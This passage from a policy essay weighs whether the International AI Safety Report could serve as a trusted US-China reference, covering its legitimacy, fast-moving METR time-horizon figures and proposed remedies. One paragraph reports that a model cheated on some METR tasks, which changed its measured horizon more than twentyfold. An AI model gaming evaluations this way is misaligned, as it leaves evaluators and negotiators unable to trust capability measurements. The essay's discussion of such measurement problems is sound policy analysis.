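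Cash and colleagues also point out that most officials cannot judge the science themselves, so they look at who took part and which organisations were involved. A Chinese official who has never read the Report could therefore form an unfavourable opinion of it from the contributors' page.

Their evidence comes from water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. The users in those fields had conflicting interests but were not preparing for a possible war with each other. Distrust should matter more between China and the United States, so if anything the study probably understates the problem.

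People close to the Report have raised the same concern. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on a workshop that Oxford University's AI governance researchers and the Carnegie Endowment held in July 2024. The paper praised the interim edition but objected that Britain had set the procedures on its own and given the Chair full editorial control. It also noted that the few dozen countries involved were largely rich, and that the Irish nominee had found the text's tone "excessively negative". It considered China's inclusion crucial for any successor. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the paper, were later listed as writers of the Report's 2026 edition.

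Beijing can react badly to safety proposals from the West. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but he also wanted to stop China from getting American chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded within days by warning against "fearmongering", while the state-run Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook". This is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to the Report, because Amodei proposed holding China back and the Report makes no proposals.

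The best reply to the objection is that the United States left and China stayed. If Western control decided whether a government supported the Report, China should have left first. But staying on the list requires almost nothing of China, and Chinese officials have not visibly used the findings. The American departure also means that the Report now has a legitimacy problem with two audiences. Cash and colleagues warn that including people one audience trusts can put off another, and a larger Chinese contingent would not win over an American official who already dislikes foreign accounts of AI risk.

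Chinese scientists did take part in the Report, and this could matter more than their small number suggests. The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Peter Haas argued in the early 1990s that networks of experts who share standards of evidence and a view of the problem can change how governments understand their own interests. Adler's main case was nuclear arms control, where American strategists developed the ideas and Soviet experts later adopted them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues in which Bengio and Andrew Yao take part to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. It credits those conferences with influence on the 1963 treaty.

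The comparison is encouraging but has limits. Expert networks need time and access to leaders, and the Report's Chinese advisers are not known to have taken any particular finding to a minister. Barth also found that the seismologists divided in 1959, despite their shared profession, once their governments had something to lose.

Supporters can also argue that a shared vocabulary is valuable even if nobody admits where it came from. The Brookings participants noticed a shared list of risks, and Tanner and colleagues point out that both the Report and the UN Panel identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. Engineers from two countries could start from a common list of gaps. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) suggests that experts could advise on where different countries' approaches to managing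 risk are equivalent in practice. China and the United States could then keep different rules if they had a way to tell when those rules achieve the same result.

A national study can become an international reference, so British sponsorship need not prevent the Report from becoming one. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it without any formal arrangement because the work was good and arrived when people needed it. Climate economics was, however, less sensitive than frontier AI.

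The objection seems to be a weak reason not to read the Report, but a fairly strong reason not to rely on it in a crisis. Officials readily borrow a rival's definitions when little is at stake, but they will look much harder at who wrote a document once the other side is quoting it to prove them wrong.

### Half an hour or a working week

A text that both governments trusted would also have to be current. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It used evidence published before December 2025.

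The figure comes from a type of measurement associated with METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. The time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. In the month the edition came out, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of more than 14 hours at 50 per cent success but only about an hour at 80 per cent, the success rate used for the Report's half-hour figure.

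The numbers have since risen quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people at open-ended work that requires judgement.

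A 40-hour week is 80 times as long as half an hour, but the two figures probably assume different success rates, so the real change is smaller. The doubling time gives a fairer idea of how fast the Report goes out of date. If task length doubles every seven months, as the 2026 edition reported, a figure is too low by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

after a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is

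2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

At the faster rate, tasks would already have become almost 50% longer in the roughly two months between the evidence cut-off and publication.

People who follow the field full-time have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours at 50 per cent success by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

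The measurements have also become less reliable. Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result was about 11 hours if the testers counted cheating as failure, 71 if they left those attempts out, and more than 270 if they counted it as success. METR considered none of the three reliable.

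A choice about scoring changed the answer more than twentyfold, which should worry anyone who hopes to put such a number in an agreement. In 1959 the Soviet and American seismologists disagreed about a similar choice, which stations' readings to include, even though it changed their results far less. Chinese and American engineers could easily disagree about whether a model that finds a loophole has passed the test.

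The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress that Bengio and colleagues highlighted, from under ten minutes to half an hour, falls in this easier range, so the growth since then probably represents a larger real improvement.

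In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl presented the first Key Update as a response to this speed, and the second followed within two months. Updates that frequent would keep the error in the task-length figure below a factor of two. They would not have helped in the Virginia case, where officials had only hours and needed facts about a model that may never have appeared in a published study.

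The Geneva findings also needed revision within five months. But the rock under Nevada had not changed, so more explosions and better instruments gradually made the estimates more accurate. AI systems keep changing while researchers measure them, so every figure in a technical annex on AI would need a date and a fixed schedule for replacing it.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to recruit more Chinese authors. This would make the process look fairer to Chinese officials, and researchers who know Chinese companies from the inside could improve the coverage of Chinese safety practice. Bengio could do it for the next edition without asking any government. But it would not give the text official authority, because a Chinese professor cannot commit the foreign ministry, just as Yi Zeng could not.

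Moving the Report out of British hands would address the complaint about who commissions it. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts. They liked the OECD's record of producing technical reports every year, but doubted that China could be an equal partner in an organisation of mostly rich, Western-aligned countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that links scientific organisations, scored well on independence and inclusiveness but has less secure funding. Pouget and colleagues rated the network of national AI safety institutes as the most robust against political disputes. That judgement now looks doubtful, because the American institute has dropped "safety" from its name and the United States has withdrawn its name from the Report.

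The same study recommended two assessments. Governments would help write a broad one at the UN, modelled on the IPCC, while independent scientists would continue to produce a fast, narrow one on advanced AI. The world now has two assessments, but the UN Panel consists of 40 experts rather than government delegates. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on risk without winning the political support that makes the UN useful. Involving governments more would give Beijing and Washington more of a stake in the text, but it would be slow. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and AI task lengths would double at least eight times in that period, even at the slower rate.

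Pouget and colleagues suggested obtaining private data through trusted intermediaries, which would collect companies' test results, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. This would help with the check on data, the weakest point in any crisis involving a secret American model. Both Chinese officials and American companies would have to accept the intermediary, and no existing body is an obvious candidate. Participants in the Brookings dialogue also wanted independent evaluators outside the government institutes and more data on how AI behaves in use.

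Shared tests would go further, because each side would see the results for itself. Daley proposes that agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists start testing monitoring methods together before governments commit themselves to treaty positions. He bases this on the Group of Scientific Experts, though he argues that an AI version could not take two decades and would need much shorter cycles. The testing could begin with each country running the same exercise separately. The participants would agree on the threats to consider, disclose their funding, repeat one another's work and publish ranges of uncertainty. Chinese models that anyone can download would be a practical first subject, since neither government would have to reveal a secret. The testers should decide how to score cheating before they see any results.

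A jointly commissioned study of one narrow question would help most, because it would give both governments ownership of the answer and produce something negotiators could use. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends a similar method, joint fact-finding, in which the people who will use the research help produce it, to balance credibility, relevance and legitimacy. The Report could supply the background reading and definitions, which would save the delegations weeks. The study could begin once Trump and Xi acknowledged that AI endangers both countries. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that they needed to do only that, and that a formal agreement might be "near impossible".

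Such a study could still fail as the Geneva one did. If the delegations had to choose a detection threshold, they would also be choosing how much undetected cheating their governments would accept. Each government would need to give its scientists that limit before they met, which Washington never did in 1958.
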